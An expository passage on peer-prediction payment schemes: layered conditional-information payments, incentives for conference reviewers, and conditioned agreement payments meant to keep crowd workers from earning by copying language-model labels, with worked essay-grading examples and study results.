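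*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* includes a later simulation that doesn't settle the question either. It also has 50 workers and 500 tasks, and its shirkers guess independently, in proportion to how common each answer is. With two possible answers, the most sensitive of the paper's honest rules is usually a new rule called enforced agreement. It fixes in advance how often each rater's reports should contain each answer, randomly changes surplus answers to fit, and then pays for plain matches. The changes stop raters from gaining by always giving the common answer. But if the rule requires half of the grades to be "good" and half of the essays are long, students who grade by length already meet the quota, so the rule leaves their grades unchanged and pays them the maximum.

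Ranking students by spot-checked accuracy avoids the reversal. Reading raises a student's accuracy on checked essays from 70% to 80% whatever her classmates do, so a larger prize always gives her more reason to read. If the TAs check about a quarter of the essays, this ranking is as sensitive as the CA payment when everyone in the class reads. It keeps nearly all of that sensitivity when her classmates stop reading.

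## Essays with three layers of information: paying only for what effort adds

A spot check deters raters from grading by length because the TA's grade contains information that length doesn't. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) try to get the same effect without a TA by asking raters to report the cheap features as well as the careful grade, and paying mainly for agreement that the cheap features can't explain.

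The scheme assumes that a rater who does the harder work also knows what the easier work would have shown. For example, a student who has read an essay closely knows how long it is and how well it is written. Another of the paper's examples is the question of which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine, and someone who has looked it up can still tell that most people will say Florida. If payment depends on matching other raters, that person has a reason to answer "Florida". If raters can report both answers, the designer learns both the expert's answer and what the expert thinks everyone else believes.

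### Information beyond the cheap features

Conditional mutual information measures how much one report still tells about another when we already know some third quantity. To find it for two students' grades given length, sort the essays by length, calculate the mutual information within each group, and average the results according to the size of the groups:

I(X; Y | Z) = sum over z of P(Z = z) × (mutual information of X and Y when Z = z)

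If two students both grade by length, their grades have a lot of mutual information across the whole set of essays. Conditional on length, their grades have none, because both students always write "good" for the long essays.

Kong and Schoenebeck arrange the possible signals in layers. One layer is above another if a rater can't observe the higher one without also observing the lower one. A rater reports on as many layers as she has observed, and the payment is

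payment = sum over layers of: weight × I(her reports; a peer's report on that layer | the peer's reports on the cheaper layers)

The designer chooses a weight for each layer. The conditioning uses only the peer's reports, so a rater can't change it by misreporting the low-effort features. As with plain mutual information, distorting her own signals can't raise her payment, so honest reporting pays best whatever the others do. This holds for the formula, which the designer could apply directly only if she knew how often every combination of reports occurs. Practical versions must estimate the information from the reports, and some of them have weaker guarantees.

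### Length, writing and quality

In the paper's example, ten raters judge an essay. Half of all essays are long, half are well written and half are good. Good essays are well written 80% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time, while length is unrelated to either. Every rater judges the length correctly, but they are right about the writing only 90% of the time and about the quality only 70% of the time. The table shows how much information a rater's reports give about a peer's reports, measured in nats (a fair coin toss carries 0.6931 nats).

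| What the rater observes | Peer's length report | Peer's writing report, given length | Peer's quality report, given length and writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.6931 | 0 | 0 | 0.6931 |
| Length and writing | 0.6931 | 0.2218 | 0.0041 | 0.9190 |
| Length, writing and quality | 0.6931 | 0.2259 | 0.0115 | 0.9305 |

If the teacher paid for plain mutual information (the last column), a rater who stopped at the writing would earn about 99% of what a rater making full effort would. In the quality column, a rater making full effort earns almost three times as much as one who stops at the writing.

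The column is supposed to exclude whatever writing explains, but 0.0041 remains because the peer misjudges the writing of one essay in ten. A second opinion on the writing helps correct those mistakes, and the corrected judgment predicts quality slightly better. Length leaves no such remainder because everyone sees it correctly.

The difference in cost is large. Two of the ten raters need 1 unit of effort to observe length, 2 to reach writing and 5 to reach quality. The other eight need 1, 4 and 10. Under plain mutual information, judging quality adds 0.0115 to a rater's total and takes each of the two efficient raters 3 more units of effort, so the teacher would have to pay about 261 per unit of information. Those two would then earn about 243 each for 5 units of effort. The other eight would stop at the writing and earn about 240 each, for a total of roughly 2,400. Deducting a fixed amount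 from everyone would again leave unlucky raters in debt.

### How large the weights have to be

Kong and Schoenebeck choose the weights so that the two efficient raters find it worthwhile to judge quality. Call the weights a for length, b for writing and c for quality. What an efficient rater keeps after full effort is

0.6931a + 0.2259b + 0.0115c − 5

and this must exceed what she would keep by stopping earlier or doing nothing:

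- stopping at writing: 0.6931a + 0.2218b + 0.0041c − 2
- stopping at length: 0.6931a − 1
- doing nothing: 0

Among the weights that meet these conditions, those with the smallest total bill are barely above zero for length, 0.5562 for writing and 423.8571 for quality. With these weights, full effort earns 5, stopping at the writing layer earns 1.86, and reporting only the length earns almost nothing. The total bill is 10, compared with 2,400 under the plain payment.

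The solution isn't unique. The writing weight can rise from 0 to about 1.5 without changing the bill, as long as the quality weight falls from about 435 to 405. The quality weight always has to be around 400 because it is multiplied by only 0.0115, and the product must cover most of the 5 units of effort.

The teacher pays less but also gets less work. None of the payments covers the effort of the other eight raters, so they do nothing, and she gets two careful opinions. To make all ten judge quality, she would need a weight of about 870, and the bill would be 100.

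### Comparing only essays that look alike

Kong and Schoenebeck's multi-task version replaces the information formula with something close to the CA payment. It picks an essay at random, keeps only the essays for which peers reported the same cheap features as for that one, and applies the usual reward and deduction within that group. On average, the result equals half of one form of conditional mutual information, so the rule doubles it before applying the weight.

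In the class from the earlier sections, half of the essays are good, careful readers are right 80% of the time, and length matches quality 70% of the time. Suppose everyone reports the length as well as a grade. Among the long essays, careful readers write "good" on 62%. Two of them match on the same essay with probability 0.68 and on two different long essays with probability 0.53, so each earns 0.15. The same holds among the short essays. A student who grades by length gives the same grade to every essay in the group, and the deduction takes everything away. Before applying any weight, the payments on the quality layer are:

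| | Peer reads carefully | Peer grades by length |
|---|---|---|
| Student reads carefully | 0.15 | 0 |
| Student grades by length | 0 | 0 |

Under the CA payment, two length graders earned 0.50 each and reading added only 0.06 in a careful class. Here length graders earn nothing and reading adds 0.15. If a student needs 0.03 to make up for the effort of reading, she has reason to read as long as fewer than about 80% of her peers grade by length. Under the CA payment, that limit was 7%. Everyone grading by length is still an equilibrium, but it now pays no better than everyone writing "good".

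The proof assumes that careful judgements remain positively correlated within each group, and that a rater's own signal on a layer contains everything she knows about a peer's signal on that layer. The length, writing and quality example violates the second assumption, because judging quality raises the writing entry in the table from 0.2218 to 0.2259. The multi-task guarantee therefore doesn't strictly cover this example.

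In practice, it can be hard to find enough essays that look alike. A student needs at least two essays in the chosen group to earn anything on the quality layer. Suppose she grades five essays, and each cheap feature splits the essays evenly and independently of the others. She then has at least two in the group 81% of the time with one feature, 37% with two, and 1% with five. A teacher who lists many features will therefore rarely be able to pay for quality.

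### What large weights do to small errors

The small quantities in the quality column are hard to measure, and the weights multiply every error. In the three-layer example, the multi-task version pays a careful rater an average of 0.062 on the quality layer, and pays 0.035 to a rater who reports her opinion of the writing as her judgement of quality. The teacher has to multiply both payments by about 111 to make the 3 extra units of effort worthwhile. A careful rater then gains 111, loses 111 or gets nothing on each essay, with an average gain of about 7. After 50 essays, roughly one careful rater in four would still have a negative total.

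The learning version is for a designer who doesn't know the layers in advance. Each rater works the same way on every task and submits a complete list of answers, plus optional lists for any layers she has observed that take less effort. The designer groups lists that have high mutual information with one another and treats each group as a layer. If raters whose own answers belong to one group also supply lists that belong to another, the designer ranks the first group higher. The designer can then estimate the conditional information for each layer.

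Kong and Schoenebeck analyse this version for an unlimited number of tasks. With fewer tasks, the estimates are noisy and also too high on average, since even random lists agree in some pattern by luck. By a standard approximation, a weight of 424 has the following effect on quality-layer pay in the example, where the correct figure for a careful rater is 4.9:

| Essays per rater | Average pay for careful work | Typical deviation | Average pay for tossing coins about writing and quality |
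|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 12 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 7.4 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The teacher could correct for the upward bias but not for the noise. Judging quality instead of stopping at the writing is worth about 3 on this layer, so even a thousand essays per rater would barely be enough.

The grouping step also has a problem in this example. It requires two raters' lists for the same layer to share more information than lists for different layers do. But each quality judgement is wrong 30% of the time, so two raters' quality judgements share only 0.0129, less than the 0.0185 shared by one rater's opinion of the writing and another's judgement of quality. A threshold low enough to group the quality lists together would therefore group the writing lists with them. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that honest reporting remains optimal even when the grouping is wrong, but the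 designer could no longer pay separately for quality.

### If peers report only the cheap layers

The quality layer pays a rater only if some peer has reported on quality. If every peer judges only the writing, a rater who also judges quality has no quality report to match. With the weights above, her extra work takes 3 units of effort and adds about 0.002 to her pay, because it slightly helps predict the peers' writing reports.

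For this reason, the guarantee requires at least two raters on every task to find the top layer worth their effort. The ten-rater example has two efficient raters, just enough to meet this condition. Suppose a fifth of a large class is efficient and the teacher randomly assigns three students to each essay. Only about 10% of the essays would have at least two efficient graders. The teacher would have to raise the weights until ordinary students found it worthwhile to judge quality, or work out in advance which students are efficient.

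A class that reports only the cheap layers earns very little, so students have no reason to move to that equilibrium together. But they do have a reason to misuse the form, because reports on cheap layers are optional in Kong and Schoenebeck's design, and the rule cannot condition on length if nobody reports it. Raters who all copied the length into the quality box and left the other boxes blank would each earn 424 × 0.6931, or about 294, instead of 5. One honest peer who filled in the length box could prevent this, and so could the teacher, by making the boxes compulsory or measuring the length herself.

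### Features missing from the list

Measuring length doesn't help with a feature the designer hasn't thought of. Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge that their assumption fails if raters collude to report something seemingly irrelevant, such as the third letter of an essay's third word. If the raters used that letter to choose between "good" and "bad", so that half the essays got each, and entered the result in the quality box, they would again earn about 294 each.

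Paying by plain mutual information also overpays for such a feature, but by much less. Replacing quality judgements with a shared coin toss would raise a rater's total information from 0.93 to 1.61, or about 73%. Under the layered payment, her earnings rise almost sixtyfold, because the large weight intended for quality applies to whatever the raters report in its place. (In the multi-task version, which measures information differently, the increase is about eightfold.) Layering therefore protects well against the listed features but makes unlisted ones more profitable to report.

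A form that asks only whether an essay is long or short leaves out the number of pages. Students who call the longest of the long essays "good" would still agree with each other when long essays are compared only with other long essays. They wouldn't have to settle on this feature beforehand, as they would with an arbitrary letter.

### How well do experts know what novices see?

The conditioning also fails, more gradually, if careful raters misreport the cheap layer by accident. An expert may have forgotten how an essay looks at first glance. In the class where a cheap feature matches quality 70% of the time, suppose careful readers record that feature wrongly on some of the essays, at random. When a student's peer is a careful reader, the multi-task rule then pays:

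| How often the peer records the feature wrongly | Student reads carefully | Student grades by the feature | What reading adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

At 50%, the peer's record gives no information and the payments are the same as under the ordinary CA rule. Moderate mistakes weaken the incentive to read without reversing it.

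*Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence on whether experts can predict novices. For each of 152 questions, respondents gave their own answer and guessed what other people would answer. In one question, they had to say how many times a circle revolves as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The most popular answer was three, given by 134 people, while 16 people gave the correct answer, four.

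Kong and colleagues then ranked the answers using only the pattern of guesses. If people who answer "four" often guess that others will say "three", but people who answer "three" seldom guess "four", then "four" ranks higher. The procedure counts how many respondents gave each combination of answer and guess, and it chooses the order that puts as many of the large counts as possible on guesses ranked below the respondent's own answer. (It adds up the squares of those counts, so common combinations matter most.) They compared the top-ranked answer with the most popular one:

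| Type of question | Questions | Most popular answer correct | Top-ranked answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35 | 24 | 29 |
| Positions in the board game Go | 30 | 23 | 28 |
| General knowledge | 44 | 35 | 41 |
| Pronunciation of Chinese characters | 43 | 34 | 36 |
| Total | 152 | 116 | 134 |

The ranking got 88% of the questions right, compared with 76% for the popular vote. On a question about the river between China and North Korea, it picked the correct answer although only three respondents had given it. This is fair evidence for the asymmetry that the layered payment depends on, which is that people with the right answer predict wrong answers more readily than people with wrong answers predict the right one. Without that asymmetry, the ranking would do no better than chance.

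One of the questions shows a limit to the asymmetry. Respondents had to give the probability that a taxi was blue when a witness who is right 80% of the time said it was, in a city where 85% of taxis are green and the rest are blue. People who gave the correct answer, 41%, predicted the common mistake of 80% but not the rarer answers of 12% and 20%, which people who answered 80% did predict. Kong and colleagues designed their model to allow this, whereas the 2018 payment is based on the assumption that the top layer includes everything below it. The gap may not matter much in practice, because raters who want to match one another have more reason to use a common shortcut than a rare one.

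The experiment differs from grading, however. Many of the respondents were students at top Chinese universities, and the questions had correct answers. Most respondents received a flat payment, about 80 cents for ten mathematics questions, so they had nothing to gain from misreporting, although the Go players were paid for accuracy. Also, knowing that most people will say "three" requires only one fact about one question, whereas a careful grader would have to predict how a hurried grader would judge each essay.

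Kong and Schoenebeck suggest a way to avoid relying on the expert's guess. The teacher could give some graders only 15 seconds per essay, ask others to grade properly, and pay the second group only for agreement that the first group's grades don't account for. The hurried grades would reflect what a grader can see at a glance, including features the teacher hadn't thought to list. The hurried graders would have to be honest and notice the same things as a careful grader who decided to skim. No version of the method had been tried on real raters when Kong and Schoenebeck wrote, and they called for experiments.

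### Paying conference reviewers

*Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (Srinivasan and Morgenstern, 2021) is the most detailed proposal for using layered payments. Machine learning conferences receive more papers than qualified reviewers can handle, and reviewers earn nothing for being thorough. Under the proposal, authors earn a currency by reviewing and use it to bid for a limited number of review slots. The highest bidders get the slots, and each pays the highest losing bid. The conference uses the revenue to pay the reviewers.

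At least three reviewers score each paper on a list of criteria, ordered from least to most effort. The suggested criteria are clarity of writing, reproducibility, accuracy of the claims, value of the contribution, and overall quality. The earlier criteria are included to collect signals that reviewers can get with little effort.

After submitting their scores, the reviewers play a prediction game. Alice predicts Bob's score for clarity, sees Charlie's score, and revises her prediction. She then does the same for each of the other criteria in turn. Bob predicts Charlie's scores with the help of Alice's, and Charlie predicts Alice's with the help of Bob's. With five criteria, each reviewer therefore submits five scores and ten predictions. For each criterion, Alice's payment is

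payment = a × (accuracy of her two predictions of Bob's score) + b × (improvement in Charlie's prediction of her score once he sees Bob's)

The second part rewards Alice's own score. Before Charlie predicts her accuracy score, he sees Bob's scores for clarity and reproducibility. If Alice and Bob both judged accuracy by how clear the writing was, Charlie learns nothing new from Bob's accuracy score, and Alice earns nothing from it. The first part is never positive, because even a perfect prediction scores zero under the paper's scoring rule, so b has to be large enough to make the total worthwhile.

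This design deals with two weaknesses of the original. All the scores are compulsory, so reviewers can't leave the boxes for easy criteria blank, and a reviewer who hasn't assessed a criterion has to guess. It also works on one paper at a time with three reviewers. Kong and Schoenebeck also had a single-task version, in which raters forecast one another's signals, but Srinivasan and Morgenstern point out that its uninformative equilibria can pay more than honesty. They prove that, with suitable weights, their own design has an equilibrium in which all three reviewers assess every criterion and report honestly, and that this pays more than making no effort. They can't rule out that reviewers could earn more by colluding.

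As in the essay example, the conference would choose the weights that minimize its total payment while ensuring that each further criterion adds more to a reviewer's pay than it takes in effort. To do this, it would have to know how much effort each criterion takes and how much information it adds. Srinivasan and Morgenstern list estimating these quantities as an open problem. They also ask whether the payments would vary so much that honest reviewers often ended up with a negative amount. The proposal is purely theoretical, and no conference had tested it.

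They keep bids out of the matching so that the system itself doesn't create signals of quality that take little effort to read. If papers with high bids got better-matched reviewers, a reviewer could infer the bid from how well the paper suited her and use it as a clue to quality. But reviewers can also see features that aren't among the five criteria, such as whether the topic is fashionable. If all three reviewers based their contribution scores on the topic, their agreement would look like new information and receive the weight meant for careful judgement.

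The case for paying reviewers draws on an experiment at the NeurIPS conference in 2014, in which two committees independently reviewed a tenth of the submissions. They disagreed about whether to accept 26% of the papers, compared with the 37.5% expected from random decisions, and their quality scores had a correlation of 0.55. These results leave plenty of room for better reviewing, but they don't show how much of the committees' agreement would remain among papers that were equally clearly written, and the weights depend on that. If little would remain, the weights on the higher criteria would have to be very large, as they were for essay quality, and reviewers' pay would depend heavily on luck.

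## Workers who copy a language model's labels: scoring what the model does not explain

A worker on a crowd platform can paste almost any question into a chatbot and copy back the answer without thinking. The model's answer is a low-effort signal, like an essay's length. Workers who have never met will often copy the same answer, because they use the same model or models trained on similar data. The copied answers also vary from question to question, so the CA payment rewards copiers just as it rewards students who grade by length.

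Many requesters, the people or companies that post the tasks, want workers' own judgement on questions such as whether a comment is toxic or which of two answers they prefer. A requester who wanted a model's opinion could get it herself for much less. She can also use the model's labels to work out how much of the workers' agreement the model explains, and pay only for the rest.

### How many workers use a language model

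Estimates of how many workers use language models run from under 1% to over 80%, depending on the platform and on what counts as use. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded what participants copied and pasted. They flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted using a model. In the basic five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform that many academics use, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may not have worked independently.

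The flagged answers resembled one another. When the survey asked whom people would most like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants chose a scientist, and several chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 chose a scientist.

A study funded by Prolific, which used a detection tool Prolific had built, found much less model use. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a person probably hadn't written, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from a 13th company. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, describes what appears to be the same study and names Mechanical Turk as the exception. He adds that the flagged responses looked more like traditional scripted bots than language models. His figures are for automated agents, so they may leave out people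 who paste in a chatbot's answers.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers. Of 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had seen answers they believed a model had written. About a third of those 44 had noticed that different workers' answers were very similar.

All of this evidence is about written answers, and much less is known about multiple-choice labels. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of flagged participants passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91% of the others. All three chatbots that the researchers tried passed it. Xu and Malkin therefore suspect that some people who use a model for written answers click through the multiple-choice questions themselves, without taking care.

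It is also unclear whether paying for performance would make copying more common. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) describes a registered trial of how pay and performance bonuses affect model use in surveys. The trial is due to end in December 2026, and its results will be directly relevant to the CA payment, which is a performance bonus.

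### Comparing only questions with the same model label

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapted the CA payment to multiple-choice tasks on which some workers may copy a model. Their conditioned CA payment works as follows:

1. The requester has a language model label the questions, or a sample of them, and sorts them into groups by the model's label.
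2. Within each group, she works out which pairs of answers count as agreement. The test is the same as for the ordinary CA payment, a positive Δ, but she calculates Δ separately for each model label.
3. For each question a worker answered, she picks a random peer who answered it too. The worker gains 1 if their answers agree.
4. She then picks a random question from the same group that the peer answered. The worker loses 1 if her answer to the original question agrees with the peer's answer to this one.
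5. She averages the results within each group and adds up the averages, weighting each by how common that model label is.

The only change from the ordinary CA payment is that both questions in a comparison must have the same model label. A worker who always copies the model's label, or always contradicts it, gives the same answer to every question with that label, so she earns nothing on average.

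In the essay example, the cheap signal is length, and the teacher measures it herself. Careful readers then earn 0.15 each and students who grade by length earn zero, as they did under Kong and Schoenebeck's layered payment.

That payment relied on students to report the length, whereas here the requester supplies the language model's labels. This difference matters more for a model's labels than for length, because someone who has thought carefully about a comment may have no idea how a model would label it.

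### When the requester's labels differ from the copied ones

The teacher and her students will agree on how long an essay is, but a model can give different answers to the same question. Workers may also use a different model from the requester's, or word the question differently.

Suppose students copy grades from a model that is right about 70% of the essays, and that they all get the same grade for each essay. The teacher's own model labels differ from the copied grades on a random share of the essays. The average payments are then:

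| Share of essays on which the labels differ | Two careful readers | One reads, one copies | Two copiers | Share of peers copying at which copying pays more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | Never |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 65% |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 46% |
| 20% | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 28% |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 14% |

The last column assumes that reading takes no effort. In the bottom row the teacher's labels are useless, and the payments are the same as under the ordinary CA rule.

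When copiers agree perfectly with one another, a class of copiers earns more than a class of careful readers if the teacher's labels differ from the copiers' labels on more than about 9% of the essays. The teacher's labels still help at a 10% difference, because copying then pays more than careful reading only once nearly half of a student's peers copy, compared with 14% under the ordinary rule.

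### Two guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove a strong guarantee that covers any way of combining one's own judgement with a model's answer. It has two conditions:

- Once the requester's label is known, a worker's copied label must reveal almost nothing more about the true answer.
- Once the true answer is known as well, two workers' copied labels must be almost unrelated.

If both conditions hold exactly, as they do when a teacher measures length, no strategy pays more on average than careful, honest work. Workers also can't gain by distorting the table of which answers count as agreement, even though the requester has to estimate it from their reports.

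If the conditions hold only approximately, the guarantee still permits dishonest workers a limited gain. The limit depends on the error in each condition, which is the most that certain probabilities may differ from their values under exact independence. With two possible answers and the same error in every condition, the limit is 28 times the error. An error of one percentage point therefore permits a gain of up to 0.28, more than the 0.15 that careful readers earn in the essay example. With five possible answers, the limit is 325 times the error.

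The weaker guarantee covers workers who, on any given question, either report their own judgement or ignore it and copy or guess. Zhang and colleagues call these strategies naive and consider them much more common on crowd platforms than elaborate mixtures. The guarantee requires two careful workers to earn more than two copiers, and more than a careful worker paired with a copier. The essay example meets this condition if the teacher's labels differ from the copied ones on less than about 9% of the essays.

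Even then, everyone copying can remain an equilibrium. When the labels differ on 5% of the essays, a student whose classmates all copy earns 0.10 by copying and 0.02 by reading. The class would earn more if everyone read, but no student gains by reading alone.

### How workers can gain by blending both signals

Zhang and colleagues give a counterexample that shows why the strong guarantee needs strict conditions. Two workers answer yes-or-no questions, and the requester's labels don't explain why their copied answers are related. In one version, the first worker's honest answer is "no" on 20% of the questions, and the second worker's honest answer is "no" on those questions and another 10%. They match on 90% of the questions and would match on 62% by chance, so each earns the difference, 0.28.

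The second worker can do better by consulting the model. On the extra 10%, the model's answer is "yes". If she writes "no" only when her own judgement and the model's answer are both "no", she changes to "yes" exactly the answers the first worker doesn't share. The two now match on every question and would match on 68% by chance, so each earns 0.32. (Zhang and colleagues give payments twice as large, because their formula also counts pairs of answers that differ.) Copying alone would earn only 0.20, so a requester who tested for plain copying would find nothing wrong.

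This example breaks the paper's assumption that a worker's judgement and the model's answer are related only through the true answer, because the two are related even when the true answer is fixed. A variation on the essay class shows that the problem doesn't depend on this flaw.

Suppose the students' model grades an essay "weak" if it contains bullet points and "good" otherwise. Bullet points appear in 5% of the essays and have nothing to do with quality. The teacher can't infer bullet points or quality from her labels. Careful readers earn 0.18 and copiers earn 0.095. But students who write "weak" on every essay with bullet points and grade the rest carefully earn 0.195. They always match each other on the essays with bullet points, instead of 68% of the time, and the deduction for chance agreement hardly rises.

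A student gains from blending the two signals only if classmates do the same, and the gain is small. Students who do this still have to read nearly all the essays. The requester loses less than she would if students copied, but 5% of each student's grades now reflect formatting instead of quality.

### Tests on toxicity and preference labels

Zhang and colleagues tested their conditions on two existing sets of labels. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments on political news were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. In the other, people recruited through Prolific had made 10,461 comparisons between two models' answers to the same prompt, rating on a five-point scale which was better. The researchers had five language models label the same items three times each: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small models from the Gemma, Mistral and Phi families.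 For each model, one set of labels could then serve as the requester's and the other two as those of two copiers.

The researchers concluded that the strong conditions fail. Even when all three sets came from the same model, the requester's set reduced the correlation between the other two without removing it. The evidence is less clear for hatefulness. In 20 of the 25 pairings of models, the remaining information was below 0.05, the level the paper gives for random answers.

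The weaker condition generally held when the requester used the same model as the copier, but the margins varied. On hatefulness, two people's labels shared 0.165 of information beyond GPT-4's labels, while two further sets of GPT-4 labels shared only 0.029. On preferences, the condition failed only for GPT-4. For each of the other models, two people's labels shared 0.27 to 0.29 beyond the model's labels, and two further sets from the same model shared 0.23 to 0.25. For GPT-4, two people's labels shared only 0.225, and two further sets from the model shared 0.256. By these figures, a crowd that copied GPT-4's preference labels would earn more than an honest one, even if the requester also used GPT-4.

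To test whether the payment could identify copiers, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied a model on every question, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% gave the most common answer nine times out of ten. They then scored everyone and calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen honest worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. The AUC is 1 if the scores separate the two groups perfectly and 0.5 if they do no better than chance.

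With GPT-4 as the copied model and the requester's model, the results were:

| Labels | Ordinary CA, average AUC | Conditioned CA, average AUC | Ordinary CA, level reached in 90% of trials | Conditioned CA, level reached in 90% of trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Offensiveness | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Toxicity | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Preferences | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.77 |

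The improvement on preferences was large because, before any conditioning, GPT-4's labels shared more information with a person's labels than two experts' labels shared with each other. Someone who copied GPT-4 would therefore tend to outscore an expert under the ordinary CA payment, and in the worst trials it ranked honest workers below cheaters more than half the time.

Detection improved most in the one case that violated the weaker condition, probably because copiers never made up more than a fifth of the simulated crowd and so were scored mostly against honest workers. The condition failed because of how well two copiers match each other, which would matter much more if most workers copied. A high AUC in a mostly honest crowd is therefore poor evidence that workers would be better off staying honest.

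For the other four models, the conditioned payment did better than the ordinary one in every case except hatefulness labels copied from GPT-3.5, where its AUC was 0.89 and the ordinary payment's was 0.90. It didn't always do better than a much older statistical method, which estimates the true answers and each worker's error rates together. On preference labels copied from Phi, for example, the older method reached 0.97 and the conditioned payment 0.93. But the older method was less reliable overall, and its AUC fell to 0.68 on preference labels copied from GPT-4.

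In nearly all the tests, the requester could beat the ordinary CA payment with model labels for only half of the questions.

If the requester doesn't know which model the workers use, she can calculate each worker's score once for each likely model and keep the lowest. A copier should score badly when she sorts the questions by the labels of the model he copied, while an honest worker should score reasonably well with any model's labels. This worked in tests in which cheaters chose between two models and the requester had labels from both. If every cheater used a different model, their answers would agree less, and ordinary methods could detect them more easily. Cheaters are difficult to detect when they use a popular model, or a popular way of prompting one, that the requester hasn't tried.

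The tests don't show how workers would respond to the payment, because all the cheaters were simulated and nobody was paid by this score. The simulated copiers used the same prompt as the requester, whereas real workers would write their own prompts and might change them if their pay fell. The researchers treated all the original labels as honest, though they acknowledge that some of the original workers may have cheated. The five models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than those available to workers in 2026. A stronger model might match people's judgements more closely, which would leave less agreement for the payment to reward.

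### When honest workers agree with the model

In the essay class, suppose the teacher's labels are identical to the ones students could copy, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to the readers' own. The table shows how much a student gains by reading instead of copying when all her classmates read:

| How often the model is right | Gain from reading, ordinary CA | Gain from reading, conditioned CA |
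|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.12 |
| 90% | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| 95% | −0.09 | 0.03 |

Under the ordinary payment, students lose money by reading if the model is more accurate than they are. The conditioned payment still rewards careful readers, because they sometimes notice the same mistake by the model. Paying them is worthwhile because, if the model is right 90% of the time, combining its grade with those of three careful readers would raise accuracy to about 94%.

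As the model improves, however, honest workers agree with it on more questions, and the payment for honest work shrinks. If reading an essay takes effort worth 0.03, reading stops being worthwhile once the model is right more than about 96% of the time. Scaling up the payments would restore the incentive, but it would also make pay depend more on luck, as the large weights in the layered payment do.

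The payment can also be unfair to individuals. A careful worker who happens to agree with the model on every question earns zero on average, as a copier does. In the simulation with GPT-4 and the preference labels, some of the real workers scored below the average cheater. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these workers may have had difficult questions or may have been cheating themselves, but some may just have agreed with GPT-4. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, so it would be risky to reject a worker's labels or withhold pay because of a low score alone. It also doesn't distinguish copying the model from using it as a second opinion, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

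They limit the method to tasks on which human judgement is still the standard. If models become much better than people at a task, the agreement that remains among workers may consist largely of shared mistakes. For example, a model might correctly label a comment as not hateful because it quotes an insult in order to criticise it. If several workers missed the criticism and marked the comment as hateful, the conditioned payment would reward them for agreeing with one another against the model.

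## Reviews and model answers: scoring free text without rewarding shared style

The conditioned CA payment works only when workers choose from a short list of answers, and two people almost never write the same review. But the text is often the most useful part of a review. An editor learns more from a paragraph explaining why an experiment fails than from a score of two out of five.

Language models offer a way to measure agreement between texts. Given the beginning of a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually follow gives the probability of the whole text. If the prompt also contains another reviewer's text, these probabilities change. The reviewer who wrote text A can then earn

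score = log P(B given A) − log P(B)

where B is a peer's review of the same item. The score is positive if having A in the prompt makes B more probable. When the model's probabilities are accurate, the average score equals the mutual information between the two reviews.

In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024), Lu, Xu and colleagues observe that text is easier to handle than grades in one respect, because a language model's training data already contains many examples of how one person's opinion relates to another's. The designer doesn't have to estimate this relationship from reports on many items, so the score can work with two reviews of a single paper.

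### Agreement without any judgement

Suppose two people review a conference paper about a robot that folds laundry. The table lists four features their reviews might share, with invented probabilities. For simplicity, the total score is the sum of the scores for each feature, calculated with natural logarithms.

| What the reviews share | Probability in B without A | Probability in B given A | Score |
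|---|---|---|---|
| The topic, a laundry-folding robot | 0.1% | 50% | 6.2 |
| A layout with numbered strengths and weaknesses | 20% | 80% | 1.4 |
| A stock complaint about "limited real-world validation" | 5% | 50% | 2.3 |
| A missing control experiment that both reviewers noticed | 2% | 20% | 2.3 |

If two careful reviewers write in their own styles, their reviews share the topic and the mention of the missing control, so each reviewer earns 8.5. If two reviewers paste the abstract into the same chatbot, their reviews share the topic, the layout and the stock complaint, so each reviewer earns 9.9 without judging anything. If one reviewer is careful and the other uses the chatbot, their reviews share only the topic, and each reviewer earns 6.2.

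Subtracting log P(B) has the same purpose as the CA deduction. A phrase that appears in nearly every review is already probable, so reviewers earn little for sharing it. But the CA deduction comes from the raters' own reports, whereas P(B) comes from the language model's general knowledge of reviews. If everyone at one conference uses an unusual template, the model still gives it a low probability, and they all earn something for sharing it.

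### Adding the abstract to the prompt

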